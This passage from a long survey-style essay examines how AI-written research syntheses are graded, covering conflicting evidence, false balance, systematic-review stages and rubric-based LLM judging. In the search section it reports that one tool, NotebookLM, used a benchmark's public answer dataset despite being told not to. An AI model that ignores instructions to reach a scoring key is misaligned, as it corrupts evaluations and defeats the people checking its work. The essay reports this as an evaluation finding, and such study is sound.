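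When the models then answered the questions, the best ones usually matched the reference answer more than 90% of the time on the other three types. On substantive conflicts, agreement ranged from 4.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 33.9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, even though the prompt gave the type of conflict and included an instruction to choose one main conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure of scientific judgment. In 69% of the 5,376 failed answers to these questions, the model had not committed to a conclusion. Such an answer fails under the marking rules "even if scientifically defensible". The number of studies is also not a sufficient reason for a choice under these rules, which conflicts with a score like CS-R. A report that described the magnesium trials fairly and left the question open could score well on ConflictScore and pass *DeepTRACE* but would fail under these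 rules.

There was a different problem with the models that committed to a conclusion more often. In 42% of Gemini's failures and 29% of GPT-6.1 Terra's, the model chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported, but the reviewers had preferred another. One question was whether a common genetic variant affects the risk of bowel cancer. The reference answer was that the variant raises the risk, but Gemini concluded that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the abstracts. Many experts would rank a meta-analysis above single studies, so Gemini was not clearly wrong.

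The reviewers' choices deserve some trust because the reviewers had a policy of favouring stronger evidence, such as randomised trials over preliminary findings, and kept only questions where one conclusion seemed clearly better supported. After two reviewers and an automated filter had checked the samples, 1,440 of 1,500 compatible questions remained, compared with 780 of 1,500 substantive conflicts, which suggests how hard the conflicts were to judge. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the conflicts where people would find it hardest to agree on an answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that other interpretations may have some support in highly contentious cases.

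When the prompt included the type of conflict and the rule for handling it, models made the required choice in 17% of answers, up from 6%, but agreement with the reviewers rose by less than one percentage point. The abstracts supported the claims and reasons in 71% of answers, down from 75%, and 61% of answers stayed consistent from conclusion to caveats, down from 67%. Rewarding firm conclusions in training might therefore produce more of them without improving their quality.

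### False balance

False balance, the opposite error to one-sidedness, is presenting an established finding and its fringe rejection as comparably credible. *DeepTRACE*'s test would encourage it on a settled question. The test counts an answer as one-sided if it gives ten good reasons to accept evolution and none to reject it, and adding a creationist's objection without a reply would fix the score. ConflictScore has a similar weakness. If the search returns one page of vaccine misinformation and nine reliable pages, ConflictScore treats "Vaccines are safe" as a claim in conflict, and the report can improve its score by hedging.

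Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models drift towards false balance when a user sounds sceptical about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. Across 135,000 single-turn answers, none of the three small open models did so overall. On climate, Llama used language asserting the scientific consensus nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen also became somewhat more assertive, though softer in tone, and Mistral hardly changed. However, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly, and it became less firm about the basic facts of climate change over five turns of growing scepticism.

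These results rely mainly on phrase counts, because the language model judge gave nearly every answer the same score on its scale from 0 to 3. More importantly, Cheon could identify false balance only by choosing topics with a well-documented consensus. Hedging that would be a fault in an answer about evolution could be accurate in an answer about ANP and renin.

Researchers also use different definitions of balance. One of the judge prompts in *WARP* (2026) rewards an answer for covering more distinct viewpoints, even if rare opinions get disproportionate space. That can make sense for summarising what sellers think of an online service, where each opinion is part of the subject, but much less for summarising evidence. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) argues that diversity is valuable when it reflects the range of informed views, and that claims have to meet standards of accuracy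 and logic that values do not. The distinction is useful, but someone still has to decide which views are informed.

### What a grader must assume about the evidence

To call a report unbalanced, a grader has to compare it with the balance it should have had. Suppose a report on magnesium devotes 10% of its argument to the case for a benefit and 90% to the case against. It is biased against magnesium compared with an even split, and more so compared with a count of the eight documents, seven of which favour magnesium. Fixed-effect weights put 98% of the evidence against magnesium, so by that standard the report slightly overstates the case for a benefit. Random-effects weights put 43% against, so by that standard the report is strongly biased against magnesium. The grader cannot choose between these targets without taking a position on the evidence. A human editor would have the same problem,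 so it is not specific to automated grading.

The argument is weaker against graders that look only for gross faults. A report on magnesium that ignores ISIS-4 is unbalanced whichever target for balance is right. The grader has to assume only that each side deserves some space, which is reasonable for most ProCon debates but not for evolution.

A grader can also ask the same question twice with opposite slants, as in *SWAYed by False Premises*. If a system concludes that magnesium works in one report and that it doesn't in the other, at least one conclusion is unjustified, and the grader doesn't have to determine which. But a system that always favours magnesium would pass this test.

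A grader can also check for double standards without judging the dispute. If a report dismisses one magnesium trial because it had only 200 patients and then relies on another with 100, the inconsistency is clear. But two reports could each apply their standards consistently and still disagree.

Beyond these checks, the grader needs a position to grade the synthesis against. On climate change, it can use the documented consensus. On magnesium, it would first have to classify the question as settled or still open, and that choice would determine whether it penalises hedging or confidence.

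*Super Research* grades reports against the reference graph, which makes the scores steadier. Across three language models, objectivity scores varied by about 1% with the graph and about 8% when the models judged reports directly. But if the experts who helped build the graph had misjudged the evidence, the scores from all three models would reflect the same mistake.

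## What can be checked at each stage of a systematic review

A systematic review reaches its conclusion in stages, and a grader can check some of them without taking a side in the dispute. The table shows what evaluators usually treat as correct at each stage.

| Stage | What reviewers do | What usually counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for every study on the question | The list of studies in a published review |
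| Screening | Discard studies that do not meet the criteria | Decisions that several people agreed on |
| Data extraction | Copy results and other details from each study | What the study's own report states |
| Appraisal | Rate how far each study's design could have distorted its result | Published ratings, often Cochrane's |
| Pooling | Combine the results statistically | The output of a stated formula |
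| Conclusion | State what the evidence shows | The conclusion of a published review |

An evaluator can check extraction against the trial report and pooling against a formula. At the other stages, the evaluator can compare the work with a record of what earlier reviewers decided. We would therefore expect agreement to be lower at stages that require more judgement, and it mostly is.

Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) covers 34 papers on automated searching and screening, most of them biomedical. Automation may do worse in the social sciences, because abstracts there often give only the problem and the method, while medical abstracts usually state a result.

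### Search

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave six AI tools up to four tasks each: finding articles, interpreting them, writing a synthesis and proposing future research. Their benchmark was a 2025 review, led by David Schultz, of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe.

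The search needed almost no judgement, because an article qualified if it contained that exact phrase. But the best of five tools found only 42 of the 102 articles, and the five together found 57. Most of the shortfall came from lack of access. After the researchers logged in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79. Before the login, the American Meteorological Society's website had blocked Claude Code's automated requests, even for free articles. A ranking based on the original searches would mostly have reflected which websites each tool could access.

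The sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to, so the researchers did not score its search. Any evaluator who takes an answer key from a published review also risks the tool finding and using it.

Results from medicine vary widely. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a newer system, cites a test of the TrialMind system on 100 published reviews. TrialMind's searches found 71 to 83% of the included studies, compared with 14 to 23% for baseline searches written by people. In *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, the librarian Aaron Tay reports that the search tool Undermind finds roughly 30 to 80% of the studies in published reviews.

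These figures treat the published list as complete, so a system gets no credit for finding a sound trial that the original reviewers missed.

### Screening

Evaluators usually score screening by recall, the share of relevant studies that a system keeps, and precision, the share of kept studies that are relevant. Reviewers tend to care more about recall, because a study discarded during screening will not reach the later stages.

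The strongest result for automation comes from otto-SR, a system that Cao and colleagues described in 2025. According to *PARIS*, it kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. An answer key made by a single reviewer with 81.7% recall would be missing almost a fifth of the relevant studies.

Many automated screening systems keep too many irrelevant abstracts. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, reanalysed earlier studies that used one language model. Recall was often high, but precision averaged only 0.31, so more than two-thirds of the abstracts kept were irrelevant. The researchers then accepted a decision only when three different models agreed, and left the rest to people. On 471 abstracts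 that people had screened by consensus, the three models agreed on 85%. Where they agreed, recall was 0.98 and precision was 0.92.

Those scores describe the easier abstracts, since many of the hard ones were excluded because the models disagreed on them. The models can also all agree on the wrong answer. In one of the other datasets, they rejected 15% of the relevant abstracts on which they agreed.

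AI also tends to disagree with people on borderline cases. *Prompt Specification and Expert Oversight Shape AI-Assisted Literature Review Outputs* (2026) reports exact agreement on 75% of 2,908 screening decisions, with most disagreements involving uncertainty or whether to read the full text.

### Data extraction

Copying from a paper is the easiest stage to check. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three of their tools all 102 articles and asked each to build a database, with a supporting quotation from each article where possible. A script then searched the articles for the quotations. The researchers also compared some of the other entries with the database behind the 2025 review.

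| Task | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Record whether "Spanish plume" means a stream of air | 65% | 71% | 70% |
| Record whether it means the wider weather pattern | 71% | 64% | 75% |
| Separate articles that discuss the plume from those that only mention it | 35% | 36% | 67% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that agreement falls as a task requires more judgement, because the tools and the articles are the same in every row. All three tools correctly classified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions in that group. Labelling every article a passing mention would have scored 82%, higher than any of the tools.

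Part of the gap may come from the answer key, since deciding what counts as a substantial discussion is a judgement. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had two researchers rate the relevance of 280 papers on sustainable food systems. The researchers' agreement with each other was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.31. Kappa was −0.008 between one researcher and ChatGPT, and 0.172 between the other and Claude. The models agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other, but neither researcher's ratings would have made a dependable answer key.

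For medical reviews, *meta-pipe* (2026) cites an extraction accuracy of 93.1% for otto-SR, though a language model graded the results. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their system with expert reviews in epidemiology and reported similar F1 scores for extraction (up to 0.788) and screening (up to 0.776).

One reason may be that extraction involves choosing figures as well as copying them, as it did in the vitamin D reviews. A grader can confirm that a figure appears in the paper, but it needs a protocol to judge whether the review should use it.

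### How well human reviewers agree on risk of bias

At the appraisal stage, reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias. Cochrane's original tool has them check things including how the researchers randomised patients, whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and how many dropped out. The 2019 revision, RoB 2, has detailed questions in five areas, and reviewers use it to rate a trial as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

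Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, tested the older tool on 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews. Pairs of trained reviewers, who had not seen Cochrane's ratings, assessed each trial and settled their differences. Their agreement with Cochrane was good on how the trial's researchers had generated the random sequence (kappa 0.62), but almost no better than chance on the overall rating (kappa 0.02). The new reviewers rated 31 trials as high risk, compared with 66 for Cochrane's reviewers.

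The rule for the overall rating helps explain the drop. The new panel rated a trial as high risk if any of seven items was high, so disagreement about a single item could change the overall rating.

Kappa for the overall rating was 0.55 within the new panel. In *Effect of standardized training*, da Costa, Resta and colleagues (2014) suggest that intensive training and written decision rules may explain why the panel agreed better than raters in earlier studies. They planned an experiment in which two students would attend a lecture and two others would also get standard instructions and practise on ten trials. The comparison between panels is weaker evidence than such an experiment, because the reviewers and trials differed as well as the training.

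Agreement that comes from following the same rules doesn't show that the rules are right. Cochrane's handbook tells reviewers to consider whether blinding matters for the outcome in question, but the students' instructions treated blinding of patients and therapists as always necessary. Another team could write a different rule and agree among themselves just as well, which would explain how a panel's agreement can be 0.55 among its own members and 0.02 with Cochrane.

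Reviewers then have to judge all the evidence on an outcome together. Many use GRADE, which rates the quality of a body of evidence from high to very low. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers apply it to three reviews. Agreement on overall quality, measured by kappa, was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In the third, where kappa could not be calculated, the reviewers agreed 58% of the time.

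Reviewers agreed more when they could rely more on a statistic. On whether the studies' results were consistent, kappa reached 0.84 and 0.79 in two of the three reviews. Reviewers could use a standard statistic to judge this if there was a meta-analysis. On whether the estimate was precise enough, kappa was about 0.2 in all three reviews. That judgment depends on how large an effect would matter to patients, and many fields have no accepted threshold.

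### Language models and the answer key for bias

Four recent studies compared language models with published risk-of-bias ratings. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) also included new reviewers' ratings of the same trials. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) used only the published ratings. The table shows how often the overall ratings matched exactly, although Lai, Lin and Liu merged "some concerns" with "high risk".

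| Study | Model | Trials | Model and published ratings | Model and new reviewers | Published ratings and new reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 57.5% | 65% | 85% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | 50 | 36% | 46% | 54% |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75 | 50.7% | – | – |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29 | 79.3% and 86.2% | – | – |

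Claude's score in the first row depends on whose ratings serve as the answer key. Claude rated each of the 20 trials twice, and 23 of those 40 ratings matched Cochrane's, while 26 matched the new reviewers'. Some Cochrane reviewers assumed that an experienced research team had concealed the allocation properly even if the paper did not say so, while the new reviewers used only what the main text reported. Both approaches are defensible, but a model could lose marks for following the one the answer key doesn't use.

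However, the key does not explain most of Claude's mismatches. The two groups of people agreed on 17 of the 20 trials, and the totals imply that at least 11 of Claude's 17 mismatches with Cochrane were on those trials. Some were plain mistakes. In one case, Claude correctly quoted a paper saying that a psychologist had used Excel's random number function to produce the list of patients, but then answered that the paper gave no information about the method.

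The sample from Gandhi and colleagues gives more reason to doubt the published ratings as an answer key. The original reviewers and the new panel agreed on only 27 of 50 trials, so a system that copied the panel perfectly would have scored 54% against the published ratings. The model matched the panel on 23 trials, four fewer than the original reviewers did. With only 50 trials, that gap is weak evidence that the model was worse.

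As expected, GPT-4o's ratings in the experiment by Rose and colleagues matched Cochrane's more often for randomisation (78.7% of trials) than overall (50.7%). When GPT-4o repeated its overall ratings, they matched its earlier ones 74.7% of the time. It saw only the methods section of each paper, which made its task harder than the reviewers'.

Lai and colleagues' model, by contrast, did better on the overall rating than on the separate areas of bias, where accuracy averaged about 75%. Its worst area was randomisation, at 62.1%. But merging two of the three categories made the overall task easier. When Rose and colleagues merged "unclear" and "high", their figure rose from 50.7% to 70.7%. The sample of 29 trials is also small. Still, judgement caused most of the errors. In 55 of the 74 mismatches on separate areas, the model had found the same information as Cochrane's reviewers but interpreted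 it differently.

The key also had a typing error that affected three of the ratings for one trial. Correcting it raised some of the model's scores but lowered one, because the model had happened to give the same wrong answer as the key.

High agreement can also be uninformative. Huang and colleagues rated another 20 trials for the effect of sticking to a treatment, and both groups of people rated every one as high risk overall, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have scored 100%. Claude agreed in 70% of cases when it chose the overall rating itself, and in 90% when the researchers put its answers to the detailed questions through Cochrane's official algorithm, which is a useful way to divide the work.

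All four studies used models from 2024 or 2025, and current models may well make fewer mistakes. But even a better model could not match both groups of reviewers when they disagree. Claude was already much faster than the human reviewers, taking about two minutes per trial compared with their half an hour or so.

### Pooling

Pooling comes late in a review, but anyone with the extracted numbers and the chosen formula can easily check the calculation by running it again. Rerunning it would not show whether the reviewers had chosen the right formula, which was part of the dispute over magnesium.

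A protocol makes a review's choices visible. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that automates a whole meta-analysis. Before the search, one of the system's agents writes down the treatments to compare, the criteria for including studies, the outcomes and the analysis plan. A grader can then check whether the system kept to its plan. This check prevents the system from trying several methods and reporting the most striking result, but a system that followed a bad plan would also pass.

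A tougher test is to run the whole process and see whether the results match a published review. *PARIS* reports that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. That is better evidence than high scores on separate stages, since a missing trial or a wrong number can change the pooled estimate. *meta-pipe* presents a system design without a comparable test and acknowledges that otto-SR has met a validation standard that its own system has not.

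An estimate can match the published figure despite errors that cancel out or are too small to matter. When a system updates a review, new trials may change the result, so a difference from the published figure is not necessarily a mistake.

### Matching a published conclusion

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) leaves the earlier stages out of its test. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and provides the studies the reviewers used for each question. The model has to answer that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that there were insufficient data.

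The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Both models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. The models did best when the review found a clear effect and worst when it called the effect uncertain. DeepSeek V3 matched the review 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did.

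Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. That may be right, and telling the models to consider study design did not remove the problem. But DeepSeek judged what each study showed individually, so the measure partly reflects its reading of the studies. If it misread every study on a question, that question would probably fall into the 41% group, even if the studies agreed with the review.

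The line between "no difference" and "uncertain" also depends on wording. The people who wrote the key marked "no significant difference" as "no difference", but a small trial can fail to find a significant difference even when the treatment has a large effect. Another team of reviewers could look at the same result, with its wide margin of error, and call the effect uncertain. A model that chose "uncertain" would then be right or wrong depending on which team's wording the key used.

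A match with a published conclusion shows that a model can reach the same answer as one group of reviewers when given the studies they chose. If the question is settled and the review used sound methods, a match is good evidence that the model read the studies properly. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model could have guessed from a short list of answers or seen the review in training. It is also little evidence that the reviewers were right, since another review of the same question might have reached a different conclusion.

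### Accurate syntheses and overstated consensus

A full written synthesis is harder to mark than a choice between five answers. Al Kalbani and colleagues had Codex, NotebookLM and Claude Code each write a synthesis of the 102 articles, covering ten set themes. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, scored them from 1 to 5 on writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness. One was Schultz, who had led the benchmark review, and the other was a specialist in severe storms who had not worked on it.

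Both experts found the syntheses largely accurate, with average accuracy scores between 3.6 and 4.3, and both scored every tool lower for insight. They disagreed about how much lower, with the independent specialist's insight scores averaging between 2.3 and 2.5 while Schultz gave Claude 4.2. Their ratings matched only 24% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random ratings. They also ranked the tools differently, although the specialist's overall averages were so close that her ranking means little.

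They did agree that all three tools expressed more confidence than the articles justified when the theme was areas of agreement in the literature. The phrase "absolute consensus" appeared in one synthesis, although the prompt had told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. This is a serious error in a contested literature because readers may not learn that there is a dispute.

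Another error would probably have passed a claim check. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition was warm, dry air above a moist layer. A grader would have found support for the claim in the articles, and only someone who knew the history of the term would have seen the problem.

The prompt may have contributed to the low marks for insight, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and did not ask for interpretation. It also named several of the field's known problems, so we can't tell whether the tools would have found them unprompted. When asked about future research, Codex and Claude gave recommendations close to those in the benchmark review. Each tool ran only once on each task, so a second run might have gone differently.

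### One corpus and two reviews

Lahlou and colleagues show how much a conclusion can depend on screening. Two researchers picked the 31 papers they considered most relevant from the team's 280 on food systems, and Claude picked its own 31. The two lists shared six papers, when random choice would have produced three or four. Claude then used the same prompt to write a review of about 1,500 words from each list.

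The two reviews took different orientations, though nobody had asked for either. The review of the papers Claude selected was mainstream and politically neutral, and followed the field's standard theory, in which innovations develop in protected niches and then spread. The review of the papers the researchers selected criticised that theory without explaining it, and emphasised power, inequality and the legacy of colonialism.

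The comparison covered only one topic, and Lahlou and colleagues made it themselves, knowing which review was which. The second review also left out 11 of its 31 papers, so the selection of papers was not the only thing that shaped it. But the reviews differ greatly, and a different set of papers could plausibly produce that difference.

A grader that checked each review only against its own papers could pass both. It could also miss that a review had used a study's figures to make a different point from the study's own. The second review correctly reported that conservation work brought in less than 10% of income for 81% of the Dutch farms in one study, and used this to question whether markets could support sustainable farming. The study had used the figures to show that subsidies were essential.

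A record of the screening decisions would help. Xue and colleagues designed ReviewPilot to give a reason for every paper it excludes, so readers can see which papers were left out and object. Such a record cannot include papers that the search never found. Saadi Lahlou knew of a theory outside the mainstream that fitted his team's field data well, but he didn't mention it because he wanted to see whether the process would bring it up. It did not, so he had to add the theory himself.

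## Scoring with rubrics

A grader with a rubric can score qualities that a claim check misses, such as whether a report on magnesium explains why the results of ISIS-4 differed from those of the small trials. Each criterion turns part of an overall judgement into a question with a short answer. Someone still has to choose the questions, and on a contested topic that choice can favour one side.

### Who writes the criteria

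Many developers ask experts to write criteria for each task. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, experts wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task. They labelled each one objective or subjective, gave it a weight, and specified target figures and tolerances so that a judge would not have to search the web. *Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, saves some of this labour by having a language model draft the criteria from an expert's model answer. Experts then rewrite the draft, and at least one other expert in the field reviews it.

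*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) also uses a second clinician as a reviewer, and describes this as turning one expert's opinion into "specialty consensus". That is optimistic for a disputed question like magnesium, where the second clinician might expose the dispute but might also happen to share the first expert's view.

Developers can also take criteria from published surveys. For *ResearchQA* (2025), a language model read a question with an answer from a survey article and wrote criteria for what a good answer should state, explain and cite. The model also wrote some criteria from the question alone, but about 61% of the final ones came from the survey. This method is much cheaper than paying experts. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the benchmark has 21,400 questions in 75 fields. However, a rubric from a single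 survey has the same weakness as a reference answer from a single review.

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of source matters. They built rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, typically combining 30 reports on the same type of research. A typical report covered only 54% of the analytical questions in the combined rubric. When they scored ten AI systems on only the questions in each task's source report, scores rose by an average of 10.5 points, and the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.60 with the original. Some of this reflects the type of report, since a retrospective review covers less than a full company analysis, but a rubric from one source clearly gives a partial view even when sources don't disagree.

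Language models can write criteria without an expert text, but the results have been mixed. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picked the better of two answers 92.0% of the time with human-written criteria and 61.0% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When Gemini was the judge, the same switch in criteria reduced its accuracy from 83.0% to 54.0%.

Model-written criteria also change from one attempt to the next. For *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three rubrics for each coding task from the same prompts. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated markings with one rubric. A developer who tests a grader only by rerunning the judge with the same rubric would miss most of this variation.

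Model-written rubrics may still be useful for finding bad reports. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) reports that these rubrics tracked expert ones more closely when a response got worse than when it improved.

### Marks and weights

A judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met. Some criteria instead have ordered levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, or unordered categories, such as "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of scoring, combine the marks in a version of the weighted mean that allows penalties:

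score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

An intermediate level earns a mark between 0 and 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so a report with an invented trial would lose points. The framework sets any negative score to 0.

Suppose a rubric for the magnesium question has one criterion for describing all the main trials (coverage) and another for explaining how far to trust each trial the report uses (appraisal). Report A describes every trial but assesses none of them. Report B assesses a few trials carefully and leaves out the rest.

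| Report | Criterion met | Score if coverage has weight 3 and appraisal 1 | Score if coverage has weight 1 and appraisal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coverage | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| B | Appraisal | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

With equal weights the reports would tie, so the ranking depends on the developer's view of what matters more. A researcher planning a new trial might prefer A's full list, while a doctor with a patient waiting might prefer B.

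The number of criteria also acts as a weight. If a rubric has ten coverage criteria worth 1 point each and one appraisal criterion worth 3, appraisal contributes only 3 of the 13 points, or 23%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the marks within each analytical question before combining the questions. They also give double weight to questions that only a minority of the source reports address, to emphasise deeper analysis. The pyramid method instead gives more weight to content that appears in more of the references.

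Weights often matter less than in the two-report example. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes a rubric for ranking sets of search results and compares its rankings with 2,000 human choices. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement only from 79.3% to 79.0%, while removing the criteria for faults lowered it to 72.8%.

If one report is better on nearly every criterion, almost any weighting will rank it first. The choice of weights matters more when systems have different strengths. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first under five other weightings, but GLM-5.3 took the lead when they counted only the questions that most source reports address.

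### What a criterion can ask about a dispute

The developer also has to decide what a report must say about the disputed point. The table shows three possible criteria for magnesium and how three reports would score on each. Two of the reports argue carefully for opposite conclusions, and the third says only that experts disagree.

| Criterion | Careful report in favour | Careful report against | Report with one remark |
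|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that magnesium does not reduce deaths | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Mentions that experts disagree | Met | Met | Met |
| Explains why ISIS-4 and the small trials may have differed, and how this affects the conclusion | Met | Met | Not met |

Some benchmarks have criteria that a report meets only if it contains a particular fact or inference. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes one, DeepResearch Bench II, which has 9,430 criteria that experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing. According to Wang and colleagues, the criteria for each task come from one expert report. This is a sensible way to test for an accepted fact, but a single source is a weak basis for an answer key on a disputed question.

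At the other extreme, *Super Research* uses one of its judge prompts to score, from 0 to 10, whether a report provides "multiple perspectives on controversial issues". The prompt does not specify how well the report has to explain those perspectives, so a judge could reasonably give credit for a sentence saying that some cardiologists favour magnesium and others do not.

Wang and colleagues' criteria specify what to analyse without prescribing the answer. For an oil company, one criterion requires a comparison with named competitors on like-for-like figures, not with an industry average. The last criterion in the table takes a similar approach to magnesium. It is not fully neutral, because a cardiologist who considers the question closed might see no need to discuss the small trials at length, but it treats the two careful reports alike and excludes the empty remark.

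The main weakness of a rubric item that asks for an explanation is that a bad explanation can also meet it. For example, a report might attribute the difference between two sets of trials to something that happened in neither. Wang and colleagues therefore separate completeness, which measures whether the required analysis is present, from the validity of the argument.

### Where judges disagree

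Wang and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, mark the same 989 reports. The models agreed far less about validity than about whether required content was present. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 for required content. For ten rules about flawed facts, evidence and reasoning, the median kappa was 0.16, and the highest was 0.29, for errors in calculation. Under the rule on how reports treat their sources' qualifications, DeepSeek flagged 341 passages of analysis and GPT flagged 25, with only eight in common.

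Such a rule would be useful for contested research, where a report can mislead readers by dropping a study's caveats. Agreement may have been low partly because the rules used terms such as "overstated" without a fixed threshold. DeepSeek also used a lower reasoning setting for these rules than for the content checks.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a smaller difference using ResearcherBench, a set of 65 open questions about AI research. AI researchers wrote 931 criteria for it, with weights from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for a core finding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored reports from three deep research systems against these criteria.

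| Type of criterion | Pairs of marks | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

It makes sense that judges would disagree more about critical-analysis criteria, which concern strengths, limitations or the quality of an assessment, than about whether a report lists certain items. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and some belong to several groups. Because the judges applied each criterion to three reports, the enumeration figure comes from only nine criteria. Judges can also disagree about numbers, though the quantitative figure comes from just ten criteria.

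Much of the disagreement came from Gemini being more lenient than Claude. In 75% of the cases where they disagreed, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. The two judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 individual questions.

Human experts can also struggle with rubrics. Yang and colleagues had lawyers use expert-written rubrics to score legal documents of three intended quality levels, and the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.150 with the intended order. When the lawyers instead chose the better of two documents, the correlation was 0.908. With the rubrics, documents of different quality received the same mark in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria.

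This counts against rubrics less than it seems to. The better documents were usually longer, and an experiment that reversed the lengths suggested that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for better documents was associated with length. The lawyers may have been rewarding length itself, or the depth that came with it. The rubrics may also have missed the qualities the researchers varied, including willingness to take a position and the handling of competing interpretations. Those qualities matter a great deal in a report on a contested question but are hard to write down as criteria in advance.

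### Rubrics and scientific merit

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rubric written in advance would anticipate an expert's criticisms. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions each follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. AI systems then did the research and wrote the papers.

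Each original paper's author read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which system had produced which. Lee and colleagues split the authors' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if so, whether the automated judge had reached the same verdict.

| What the scientist assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
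|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses that a journal reviewer would raise | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

These figures are averages across papers. If every criticism counts equally, coverage in the last row falls to 75% and agreement to 64%, because the rubrics missed the most on papers where the scientists made the most criticisms. The samples are small, and the margin of error on the 69% runs from 54% to 83%. Still, the rubrics worked very well for the conditions the scientists had set in advance, and less well for overall merit, which Lee and colleagues did not design them to measure.

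In one disagreement, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. The judge rated the paper highly on both criteria covering this point because it compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist did not dispute that the comparisons were there, but the judge missed that they left the motivation unexplained. A judge could make the same mistake with a report that describes ISIS-4 and the small magnesium trials side by side but never uses one to interpret the other.

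Another problem is that the benchmark requires a paper to meet every criterion to pass, so a change in one rating can change the overall grade. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded papers four times, it gave the same rating each time on 94.9% of the criteria about the research direction, but the same overall grade to only 57.7% of papers. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on those criteria, at 89.7%, yet gave the same overall grade to 86.5% of papers. Its rating changes seem to have occurred more often on papers that were failing anyway.

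### Why physicians disagree

An analysis of physicians' marks gives good reason to doubt that judges disagree mainly because the underlying science is contested.

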